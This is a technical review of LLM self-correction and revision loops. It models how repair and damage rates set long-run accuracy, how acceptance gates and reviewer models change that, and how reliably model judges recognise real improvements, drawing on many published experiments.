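Where an answer is simply right or wrong, a short calculation predicts how accuracy changes over the rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use two probabilities. Let p be the chance that a right answer stays right in a round, and r the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If a is the share of right answers now, the share after one more round is:

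a′ = p·a + r·(1 − a) = r + (p − r)·a

Accuracy stops changing when a′ = a. Solving that equation gives the limit:

a* = r / (1 − p + r)

Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation gives a′ − a* = (p − r)(a − a*). The distance to the limit therefore shrinks by the factor p − r in every round, and after t rounds:

aₜ = a* + (p − r)ᵗ · (a₀ − a*)

If p = 0.9 and r = 0.2, the limit is 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.667, and each round closes 30% of the remaining distance to it.

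| Round | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 63.9% | 68.9% |
| 10 | 66.2% | 67.0% |

The same reviser improves a set of answers whose accuracy starts below the limit and damages a set that starts above it. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, but that is true only for loops that start below it.

Accuracy can also hold steady while many individual answers change. Of 300 answers at the limit, 200 are right and 100 are wrong. In the next round, 20 right answers become wrong and 20 wrong ones become right, so accuracy stays the same although 40 answers have changed. On average, a right answer stays right for ten rounds and a wrong one stays wrong for five. Someone who stops the loop at an arbitrary round gets each answer as it stands in that round, whether right or wrong.

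Accuracy itself can oscillate if r is larger than p, because p − r is then negative. If a model changes every yes-or-no answer whenever it is asked to reconsider, for example, then p is 0 and r is 1, and an accuracy that starts at 80% alternates between 80% and 20% indefinitely.

### When a good start makes revision harmful

The better the first answers are, the more a small amount of damage costs. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses this as a break-even condition. Revision raises accuracy only if

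r > (1 − p) · a / (1 − a)

At an accuracy of 75%, revision improves accuracy only if the repair rate r is more than 3 times the damage rate 1 − p. At 95%, r must be more than 19 times the damage rate, so a reviser that damages more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this applies especially to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

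In an experiment that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly at first, but only 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich calculates that it corrected at most nine answers, since only nine were wrong to begin with, and made between eight and 17 right answers wrong. The exact numbers can't be recovered from the totals, which is a reason to record whether each answer was right before and after revision.

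### How well does the two-state model fit?

Yang and colleagues estimated p and r from one round of self-correction, used them to predict later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. They tested eight models and eight sets of questions or tasks, though not every combination. They plotted the predicted and measured curves, which lie close together, but gave no measure of the error. For Llama3-8B, p and r stayed nearly constant across rounds. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", its accuracy on school mathematics fell towards a lower limit, as the formula predicts for a prompt that makes a model abandon right answers.

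Five rounds are a better test of the curve's shape than of its limit, because with p − r = 0.7, about 17% of the initial distance to the limit would still remain. The team also set the starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100% and found that Llama3-8B always ended at about the same level. This is weaker support than it seems, because if every question had its own p and r, accuracy on each would still approach its own limit from any start. The average would too, even if a single p and r for the whole set gave the wrong prediction.

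Such a prediction can be far off, as an invented example shows. Half the questions are easy, with p = 0.95, r = 0.6 and a starting accuracy of 90%. The other half are hard, with p = 0.5, r = 0.05 and a starting accuracy of 30%. Accuracy over the whole set converges to 51%, but pooling the first round's results gives p = 0.84 and r = 0.12, which predict 42%. The pooled rates are wrong for later rounds because the mix of easy and hard questions among the right answers changes.

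Reitich found a related problem in arithmetic experiments, where pooled rates could mispredict the result on a set with a different mix of difficulty. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced the average error. The rates also depend on what the reviser sees. When Llama 3.2 solved 500 problems again after being shown a worked solution from Mistral, it corrected 32 wrong answers and changed 114 right answers to wrong ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right answers to wrong ones. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states and describes them as a deliberate simplification.

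The formula can still be useful for a single hard problem. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) points out that if r exceeds 1 − p, most answers will eventually be right, even if each round is unlikely to fix a wrong answer. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.2, a model that initially solves a problem 10% of the time would approach 67%. A model that initially solves it 80% of the time would fall toward the same 67%.

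Some of r may be luck. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that on a question with four options, a model that rules out a wrong first answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. In its tests of up to five revision passes, passes after the first added almost no information.

### Bug-fixing that breaks working code

Both rates are easy to measure in programs because tests can check every version. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in 800 solutions to programming problems, some correct and some faulty. The models saw only the current program, without the problem it was meant to solve, the test results or any earlier version. One setup had them fix a single bug per round by replacing a few lines, and another had them rewrite the whole file.

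The damage rate exceeded the repair rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, editing method, temperature and starting condition. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and replaced a few lines at a time at temperature 0, it broke a working program in 29.3% of rounds and repaired a broken one in 6.2%. With these rates, the two-state formula gives a long-run share of working programs of about 17%. This forecast is unreliable because the formula applies the same risk to every working program in every round, while some of the programs had reached a fixed point and could no longer change.

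Some of the loops alternated between a working program and a broken one. In one two-round cycle, Gemini changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. Each time it labeled the existing line a bug. Replacing a few lines led to more and longer cycles than rewriting the file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite lets the model keep the logic consistent, whereas a local change may require another change to compensate for it.

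How often answers flip between revisions depends strongly on the model. In *Instruct-of-Reflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly revise their solutions to school mathematics problems with feedback from tools. They classed 94.3% of GPT-4's runs as stable, but 89% of runs by the much smaller Llama-2 7B as unstable. These are old models, and a run can also be stable because the model keeps a wrong answer.

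Making a reviser more cautious does not solve the problem by itself, because it tends to raise p and lower r together. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B that corresponds to its judgement that code contains a bug. When they shifted the activations away from that judgement, the model stopped editing, so it kept every correct program intact but repaired none of the faulty ones. A loop needs a way to tell repairs from damage, such as test results or a reviewer, so that it can keep only the repairs.

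## What changes when revisions must pass a reviewer?

A gate helps a revision loop if it accepts a larger share of corrections than of revisions that introduce errors. In the two-state model without a gate, a right answer stays right in each round with probability p, a wrong one becomes right with probability r, and accuracy approaches r / (1 − p + r) over many rounds. The extension below adds a gate to show how much the difference in acceptance rates matters. Its rates are invented, and it is not a published result.

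Let h be the share of real fixes that the gate accepts, and f the share of harmful changes that it accepts. After a rejection, the loop tries again from the incumbent. A wrong answer now becomes right only if the reviser fixes it and the gate accepts the fix, which has probability hr. A right answer becomes wrong with probability f(1 − p). Accuracy therefore tends to

a* = hr / (hr + f(1 − p))

With p = 0.9 and r = 0.2, the ungated limit is 0.667. A gate with h = 0.8 and f = 0.3 raises it to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.03) = 0.842.

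| Gate | Limit | After 10 rounds from 50% | After 10 rounds from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| h = 0.5, f = 0.5 | 66.7% | 63.4% | 69.3% |
| h = 0.8, f = 0.3 | 84.2% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| h = 0.4, f = 0.05 | 94.1% | 76.0% | 88.3% |

If h equals f, the two cancel out, and the gate slows the loop without changing the limit. It looks useful in the last column only because a slower loop does less damage in ten rounds. If h is smaller than f, the gate lowers the limit.

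The ratio h/f therefore determines whether the gate helps. At the limit, the odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one) are (h/f) × r/(1 − p), so this gate raises them from 2 to about 5.3. The sizes of h and f still matter because they determine how quickly the odds approach the limit. The strict gate in the last row has the highest limit, but it rejects so many fixes that, from a poor start, it is still behind the more lenient gate after ten rounds.

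A similar law holds for a gate that judges fresh answers instead of changes. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves that one check multiplies the odds of a correct answer by its acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If that ratio is 1, no number of checks helps. Yang and colleagues derive that accuracy approaches 100% if a perfect checker protects every right answer and the reviser sometimes repairs a wrong one.

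These results treat the error rates as fixed. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) instead lets the false-acceptance rate vary from case to case, with the highest rates for errors that the writing model tends to make and the checking model tends to miss. If h equals f on one group of questions, accuracy on that group still tends to 66.7%, however well the gate works on other questions.

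### How large are h and f?

An h of 0.8 is realistic for at least one kind of task. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), models decided whether to accept fixes that a program had already verified as good. They accepted about 85% of the fixes to their own drafts and about 80% of the fixes to other models' drafts. The rate for other models' drafts ranged from 56% to 91%, depending on which model family had written the draft. These results don't measure f, and a high h alone doesn't show that a gate works well, because a gate that accepted everything would have an h of 1.

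Several experiments measure both kinds of error, but with the reviewer placed before the revision, where it decides whether the reviser should touch the draft at all. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives the arithmetic for one round of this:

e₁ = e₀(1 − d·s) + (1 − e₀)·φ·ρ

Here e₀ and e₁ are the error rates before and after revision. The checker flags a share d of the wrong claims, and the reviser repairs a share s of those. The checker also mistakenly flags a share φ of the correct claims, and the reviser breaks a share ρ of those. The checker's d and φ correspond to h and f. The repair rate s can be close to zero when the model never learned the relevant fact, and then better detection doesn't raise accuracy.

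Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, varied only the reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and each reviewer judged the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. Gemini then revised each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Damaged | Final accuracy |
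|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini caught the most errors, but its ratio of justified to unjustified rejections was only about 2.5. The ratio for gpt-oss-20b was about 29, but this depends on a single mistaken rejection. It may also be too high, since 16% of the model's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances. With 100 problems, the difference in final accuracy between these two reviewers could be due to chance. Gemini's reviews would have done more damage if the reviser had followed them. Of the 18 right answers that Gemini rejected, the reviser left 15 unchanged and made the other three wrong.

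### When a gate costs more than it saves

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* points out that a gate has two baselines, keeping every first answer and accepting every revision. A gate can easily beat one and lose to the other. Its gain over keeping the first answers is the number of repairs it accepts minus the number of harmful revisions it accepts. Its gain over accepting every revision is the number of harmful revisions it blocks minus the number of repairs it blocks.

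The study trained gates to decide from the first answer alone whether to revise it. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised all of them, and 86.0% with a gate. On a causal-reasoning test, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with a gate it stayed at 56.1%. The study calls its gate results exploratory because its records do not establish that every gate was tested on fresh questions.

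A gate helps more when the reviser does more damage. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) tested this on 164 short programming problems, scored by code tests. The first drafts passed 95.1% of the time. When the prompt forced the model to rewrite its code, a second call lowered the pass rate to 66.5% without a gate and to 94.5% with one. Changing that one instruction to a gentler one raised the ungated pass rate to 96.3%, which left the gate little damage to prevent. With the gate, the rate stayed at 95.1% because the gate blocked two real fixes.

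Gates that use measured results can make a large difference. *GRASP* (2026) has a model propose edits to a medical agent's written skills and keeps only those that pass a test on sample tasks. The agent scored 88.8% with this gate and 63.5% when every edit was kept. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), the scores of successive versions of a legal agent's procedures swung by several points from one step to the next. With a strict gate, the score rose from 45.3% to 55.8% on ten hard tasks. The gate prevents the score from falling, and part of the rise may come from keeping versions that scored well by luck. Neither result transfers directly to a reviewer model, because its verdict is an opinion about the text.

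### Refine-n-Judge

The loop of Cayir and colleagues at Meta is the most direct test of a reviewer model as a gate, because they compared it with the same loop without one. A single model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, does all the work with three prompts:

1. The feedback prompt asks for a critique of the current answer.
2. The refinement prompt asks for a new answer that acts on the critique.
3. The judgement prompt asks for marks for both answers on criteria such as accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. The answer with the higher total wins.

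The loop alternates whether the new answer appears first or second from one comparison to the next, and it stops at the first rejection.

GPT-4 then compared the results of the gated and ungated loops. The gated loop won about half the comparisons after one or two rounds, and up to 72.5% after more. In an example about summer, the ungated answers only grew wordier. Much of the gate's value may therefore come from stopping the loop early. Most of the 78,000 queries went through only one or two refinements, so an ungated loop that always stops after two rounds would be a stronger baseline.

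Cayir and colleagues also compared versions within each loop. In the gated loop, version 5 beat version 2 in 81% of comparisons. In the ungated loop, it won only 33%, and version 9 beat version 6 in only 40%. The contrast probably overstates the gate's effect. A gated chain has a version 5 only if the judge approved five revisions in a row, so the 81% comes from the minority of queries where revision kept succeeding, while the ungated loop produces a version 5 for every query. The 72.5% figure is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which chains got that far.

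The team then tested whether the judge would repeat its own verdicts by having it compare each pair of neighbouring answers ten more times, with the positions randomised. Agreement was 100% on the first revision but only 80% by the fourth. Between the last accepted answer and the rejected one that ended the chain, it was near 50%, which is close to chance. In the two-state model, h and f would be about equal there, and the gate would no longer separate repairs from damage. Cayir and colleagues suggest a vote among several judges.

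Models did nearly all the judging in these experiments. GPT-4 preferred the gated loop's answers to the best of ten separate answers 98.4% of the time, a much stronger result for revision than Zhou and colleagues found with their critiques. No human raters checked that preference. On one test with a definite right answer, giving the acronym for a title, accuracy rose from 74.8% with a single attempt to 81.2% with the loop. This supports the loop as a whole but doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because the comparison didn't include an ungated loop.

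The same limitation applies to the training results. Llama models trained on the refined answers did better than those trained on the original ones. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, rose from 79.3% to 84.8% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a model. Training on ungated refinements might also have produced some of that gain.

### PaperOrchestra before and after refinement

Song and colleagues compared PaperOrchestra manuscripts from before and after its gated refinement stage, but did not test refinement without a gate. In automated side-by-side comparisons, the refined manuscripts won 79% to 81% of the time and tied the rest. Each comparison ran in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties, so a simple preference for one position cannot explain the result.

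A second measure used scores from AgentReview, a simulated peer reviewer. The overall score, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.88 for papers in the format of CVPR, a vision conference, and by 1.61 for those in the format of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The simulated acceptance rate rose by 19 and 22 percentage points, respectively. These gains are weak evidence of better papers, because AgentReview is also the reviewer inside the loop and the procedure selects for revisions that raise its score.

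The study's human judges, eleven AI researchers, made 180 comparisons covering 40 papers. They compared PaperOrchestra's finished manuscripts with those of two other AI systems and with the original human-written papers. PaperOrchestra beat the AI systems by 14 to 38 percentage points on overall quality and by 50 to 68 on literature reviews. These margins cannot be credited to refinement, because the judges never saw drafts from before refinement and PaperOrchestra also searches the literature and plans each paper in ways that the other systems do not.

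What the human study can do is indicate how far to trust the automated judges. These are the Pearson correlations between their verdicts, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is no such relationship:

| Comparison | Overall quality | Literature review |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Humans and Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.74 | 0.57 |

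The models' judgments of overall quality match human judgments moderately well, which lends some support to the 79% to 81% win rate. On literature reviews, their judgments match each other far more closely than they match people's. Song and colleagues found that the models favored rigid structure, such as bulleted groups of related papers, while the researchers preferred dense facts and a connected narrative. A gate that relied on such a judge could accept a long series of changes that a researcher would undo.

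Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, used human judges to test revision on a system that edits slide decks. A critic model scores each edit from 0 to 5, and the system revises until the score reaches 4 or it has made three attempts. Twenty-six people compared first attempts with revised ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised deck in 48% of judgements and the first attempt in 11%, with ties in the rest. Among the decks that improved, the critic's scores rose by an average of 0.94 points, while scores from two models outside the loop rose by 0.61 and 0.56.

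Jang and colleagues first tested a revision loop that always returned its last version. Of the 18 tasks that needed more than one attempt, 13 improved, two stayed level and three got worse, which is good evidence for revision. They then added a rollback that returns an earlier version if the critic's score has fallen, and all three losses disappeared. This was almost bound to happen, because the losses had been identified by the same critic's scores that trigger the rollback. A separate score for visual quality, which the rollback didn't use, rose only from 4.02 to 4.06.

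### Stopping too early

Refine-n-Judge and PaperOrchestra both stop after one rejection. At the illustrative rates, a wrong answer has a 16% chance of an accepted fix in each round. If the gate rejects every other revision, stopping at the first rejection allows only one attempt to fix the answer. Two attempts would raise the probability of a fix to 29%, and ten would raise it to 83%. More attempts also increase the risk to right answers, which would have a 26% chance of being replaced by wrong ones within ten rounds.

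*ReForge* (2026), which uses a model to revise video-streaming algorithms, stops after two rejections in a row. To be accepted, a revision must also produce a gain larger than the noise in the simulations. Stopping at the first rejection makes most sense when the verdict is reliable and a second attempt would probably resemble the first. The near-random verdicts at the end of the Refine-n-Judge chains suggest that verdicts are often unreliable.

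### When a draft must get worse first

Some improvements take two steps, and the first makes the text worse. Suppose a paper would read better with its method before its results. Moving the section breaks several references and leaves terms undefined, so the reviewer gives the new version a lower score. The next revision would have fixed these problems, but the gate has already rejected the move and restored the old order. The accepted version is then at a local optimum: no single likely revision improves it, even though a series of revisions could produce a better version.

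One remedy is to accept a worse draft occasionally. *MEMETRON* (2025) does this with simulated annealing, a search method that accepts worse candidates often at first and less often as it continues. If a candidate scores d points lower than the current draft, the loop accepts it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. A draft that is one point worse has a 37% chance of acceptance at T = 1 and less than a 2% chance at T = 0.25. The rule can allow a draft to get worse before it improves, but it also accepts changes that never lead to an improvement, so the loop should store the best version so far.

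Local optima may be less of a problem for language models than for older search methods, which change one small thing at a time. *OpenJarvis* (2026), which describes a system for tuning the configuration of personal AI agents, argues this because a model can rewrite a prompt, change a tool's description and adjust the settings in a single proposal. Similarly, a capable reviser could move a draft's method section and repair its references in one call. In *OpenJarvis*, an evolutionary search did worse than a model that simply kept its best configuration.

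### Keeping several drafts

A population search keeps several drafts and revises the most promising ones, so a currently weaker draft can remain for a round or two. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, notes that this reduces the risk of getting stuck in a local optimum but does not remove it, because the search cannot recover a line of drafts after discarding every draft in it.

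*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a search around a reviewer model. Its system, MADE, breaks the user's request into requirements that can be checked one by one, then writes four solutions. A judge model marks each requirement as met or not and explains what is missing. The best solutions pass unchanged into the next round, and the top half serve as parents. A second model fills the remaining places by revising the parents using the judge's explanations. The experiments ran for three rounds.

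On DevAI, a set of 55 software-development tasks, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% for the best of the initial solutions to 61.9% after evolution. The strongest competing system reached 39.9%. But the number of tasks solved completely fell from two (3.64%) to one (1.82%). That difference is too small to establish a decline, but the gain in requirements met did not come with more fully solved tasks.

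Zhao and colleagues credit the gain to diversity and repeated evolution. They did not compare the population with a single draft revised for the same number of model calls, so the population's share of the gain is unknown. On two of their other three benchmarks, the judge agent also supplied the final scores. The average on one of these rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but the increase may partly reflect the judge's biases. The written explanations clearly helped. When the reviser received only scores, the result on a chart-drawing benchmark fell from 59.9 to 54.3, still above the 46.2 for a single attempt.

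Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, give a reason to try the simpler method first. Their search keeps one program, generates 64 or 512 edits of it per round, and replaces it with the best edit if that edit scores at least as high. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, this set a record among published methods in under five hours. Beck and colleagues also tried encouraging diversity and combining solutions, and found both unnecessary. On one of their three problems, however, all the methods they ran did about equally well and fell short of AlphaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary system from Google DeepMind.

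Making many attempts to improve one current solution can thus achieve much of what keeping a population of solutions does, at least when a program can measure each result exactly, as it could in all three problems. If a reviewer model scores the results instead, the highest of 512 scores may belong to the draft that the reviewer overrated most.

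## Can reviewer models recognise a real improvement?

In a revision loop, the reviewer has to compare drafts that are unusually hard to tell apart in quality. The current draft and the proposed revision answer the same question, usually come from the same model, and share much of their text. The difference in quality is small, and it tends to shrink with each round because early revisions fix the most obvious faults.

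The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives an idea of the cost. Each text has a strength θ, and the probability that a judge prefers text i to text j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

If the first revision raises θ by 2, the judge prefers it with a probability of 88%. If each later revision gains half as much as the one before, that probability falls to 73% in the second round, 62% in the third and 56% in the fourth. The judge's verdicts approach chance because the gains shrink, even though the judge is no worse than before. In Refine-n-Judge, the judge's agreement with its own verdicts similarly fell towards chance.

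### Accuracy by quality gap

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measured this decline by having GPT-5 judge pairs of answers to the same prompt. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, so 59.8% of the 7,000 pairs tied. The reference labels favoured one answer in 3,662 of these ties, and GPT-5 picked that answer 78.5% of the time when it compared the two directly. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the gap in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large. The reference labels were quality scores that came with the data, so some of the errors on small gaps may be errors in the labels.

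For a gate, the difference between those two accuracies is larger than it looks. If the judge errs at the same rate in both directions, the ratio h/f (the share of fixes accepted over the share of harmful changes accepted) is about 2 at 66.3% and about 16 at 94.1%. With the reviser from the earlier example (p = 0.9, r = 0.2), the share of right answers would approach 80% at the lower accuracy and 97% at the higher one. A strict gate using the separate scores would do even worse on the tied pairs, because it would always keep the incumbent.

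Brocai and Becker's tests show the same pattern in a judge's consistency. For their school reading texts and student essays, Brocai and Becker report how often a verdict survived a swap in the order of the two texts. They separate the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings from the quarter with ratings furthest apart:

| Judge | Reading texts, closest | Reading texts, furthest | Essays, closest | Essays, furthest |
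|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |

A verdict that flips when the order is swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest reading texts, so its accuracy on them can be at most 83%, even if all its stable verdicts are right.

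Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, how well a judge reproduced the human ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its consistency on the furthest pairs, but only 0.25 with its consistency on the closest pairs. A judge can therefore rank texts well and still be a poor choice for a gate.

A narrow gap can also lead to ties instead of errors. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared passages for their relevance to a search query. As the gap in relevance narrowed, they declared more ties, but when they picked a winner, they were right at least 85% of the time. A gate that keeps the incumbent after a tie would therefore miss improvements more often than it accepted worse drafts. The judges' confidence did little to identify the remaining errors. Gemma's confidence averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

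### Why benchmark accuracy can mislead

Benchmarks that pair answers from different models can hide these difficulties. On RewardBench, a popular example, two versions of the judge Skywork-Critic scored only about four percentage points apart, although one is almost nine times the size of the other. Zhou and colleagues had the same two judges pick the best of ten answers from a single model. The larger judge captured 17.7% of the possible gain over the model's default answer, compared with 3.9% for the smaller one. The researchers explain that answers from different models often differ in formatting and other stylistic features, which can reveal which is better. A reviewer acting as an acceptance gate has fewer such clues.

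Surface clues can also reproduce many human votes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built predictors that used only the surface form of two answers. These matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, and between 55% and 67% of the labels across five public sets. Agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge has understood the content.

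A single correlation over many prompts can also mislead. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The higher figure includes credit for predicting which prompts tend to get poor answers, which is useless to a gate. When the judge chose among four answers per prompt, it achieved 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought.

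### Small edits with a known effect

The cleanest test of recognition changes only one thing in a text. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* took answers written by OpenAI's o3 and planted a single error in each. The error reversed a cause and its effect, removed a crucial detail, substituted a wrong name or number, or inverted a logical condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original to the faulty copy in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error, so a small edit is not necessarily hard to judge.

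Chen and colleagues tested a subtler change, in which a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. An edit could widen the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, or increase its strength, for example from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators determined which edits changed the correct verdict. The team set thresholds at which all seven judges kept their verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits, such as changes in tone. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Every judge was less sensitive to changes in strength than to changes in scope, by 12 percentage points on average.

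Two differences from the planted errors probably explain the low figure. Overstatement is a matter of degree, and the judges assessed each claim separately instead of seeing both versions side by side. The result is still worrying for a loop that revises scientific writing, because a reviser can easily make a paragraph more fluent by removing its hedges. If the extra fluency raises the score, the loop accepts the overstated claim too.

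Reviewer models can score a paper only slightly higher after a complete revision. In *From peer review nuances to best practices*, Lu (2026) had four open models score the first drafts and final versions of papers from a dataset of 2,054 submissions to EMNLP, a language-processing conference. The authors had often changed their papers a lot, especially the methods and results, but gpt-oss-120b's average score rose only from 3.66 to 3.70, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 3.81 to 3.84. With the authors' names removed, the final versions averaged 3.78 and 3.88. The smaller model in each family gave the first and final versions about the same score, with or without the names.

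Lu assumes that the final versions are better, which is plausible after peer review, but no one rated both versions to confirm it. A difference of about 0.1 is visible in an average over many papers, but a gate judges one paper at a time, and other variation in the score can easily hide a difference that small.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a clearer rise. It took 35 human-written papers that model reviewers had rejected and revised them to follow those reviewers' comments. In a second round of review, the papers' average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02. Part of the increase may be chance, because papers selected for low scores tend to score higher when they are reviewed again.

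### When a fix competes with polish

In practice, a candidate usually differs from the incumbent in more than one way. The main experiment in the user-feedback study tested how judges weigh a substantive fix against other changes. It started with 2,000 faulty answers, made by planting each of the four types of error in answers to 500 difficult prompts on subjects such as programming and mathematics.

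1. A reviser rewrote each faulty answer twice, once with simulated user feedback explaining the fix and once without feedback.
2. A checker model that had the feedback determined whether each rewrite had repaired the error.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two rewrites without seeing the feedback.

The relevant pairs are those in which only the rewrite with feedback fixed the error, because we then know which version is better. Human annotators examined 110 of the checker's decisions and felt able to judge 94. They agreed closely with the checker, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

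When Gemini 3 Flash was the reviser, there were 205 such pairs. The judge preferred the repaired answer in 54.6% of them and the one that still contained the error in 39.0%, and called the rest ties. When the much weaker Qwen3-8B was the reviser, the judge preferred the repaired answer in 80.9% of 574 pairs. The errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not repair alone were probably also harder for the judge to notice.

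On real conversations, the judge preferred the version that had addressed the user's complaint in only 34% of pairs for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are much less reliable because the checker's agreement with human annotators fell to a kappa of 0.24 on this data, so in many pairs the supposedly better version may not have been better.

The study attributes the judge's errors to a preference for stylistic changes. Feedback led the reviser to make more changes to facts, completeness and logic, while a larger share of the changes made without it were to tone, concision and formatting. In a follow-up experiment, Gemini 3 Flash revised answers it had already rewritten without fixing the error, both with and without feedback. In the 123 pairs where only the version with feedback was now correct, the judge preferred it 34.2% of the time. Both versions had already gone through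 one round of general polishing, so a lack of polish in the correct answer does not easily explain the result.

Another possible explanation is that the second rewrite without feedback may have made other improvements, or the targeted fix may have damaged something else. No human compared the pairs, because the answers were long and technical, and the annotators could not rule out new errors. But better formatting could hardly compensate for some of the planted errors, such as a database command that deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones.

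The same judge had almost always detected a planted error when nothing else changed. Part of the drop comes from selecting harder errors, but the surrounding changes probably also obscured them. If so, a reviser that makes one targeted change at a time would make the reviewer's decision easier. But such a reviser may also cycle more, since small edits produced more and longer cycles than full rewrites in the bug-fixing experiments of Wang-Lin and colleagues.

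### Authors' next versions and one-shot rewrites

Research ideas have no planted error to look for, so Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, used what researchers did next. For each of 26 early research ideas, they paired the version the researchers developed next with a language model's one-shot rewrite. The model had no search tools, and no one had tested its proposals. To keep the writing comparable, the same model wrote up the researchers' version from the abstract of their next paper, with the results removed.

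A newer model judged each pair in both orders. A preference counted only if it was the same both times.

| Criterion | Authors' version | One-shot rewrite | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Novelty, with retrieval | 13 | 9 | 4 |

The judge strongly favoured the authors' versions on novelty and excitement, but leaned towards the rewrites on feasibility and effectiveness. In ten pairs, it preferred an untested rewrite overall. The rewrites were longer, averaging 641 words against 504, which may have helped them.

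For the last row, Li and Chen had a judge extract the claims to novelty and search for earlier literature on each one. The authors' lead over the rewrites shrank from 19–3 to 13–9. The search gave the judge more evidence, but it also penalised precise claims. The authors' specific claims belonged to a crowded field, so the search often found similar work. Some of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything, and the judge accepted them. Li and Chen conclude that a judge should treat a claim as unsupported if a search cannot match it to anything.

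A sample of 26 pairs can reliably detect only large effects. The splits on novelty and excitement are too wide to attribute to chance, but those on feasibility, effectiveness and overall quality could be due to chance. The overall comparison had 23 consistent verdicts, so a split would have to be at least 17 to 6 to be significant at the 5% level. A judge that favoured the authors' versions 65% of the time on average would produce such a split in only about a quarter of studies this size. The overall result is therefore compatible with a judge that has no preference and with one that is moderately good at recognising the authors' choice. The comparison also assumes that the authors chose the better version, but researchers sometimes pursue the weaker of two ideas.

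### Do critiques help more than another attempt?

A fair test of critiques compares revising in response to them with simply trying again. Zhou and colleagues tested their critique-guided revisions on JETTS, a benchmark that covers eight datasets in mathematics, programming and instruction following. There was no dataset on which revision clearly beat both the model's default answer and the judge's pick from ten separate answers.

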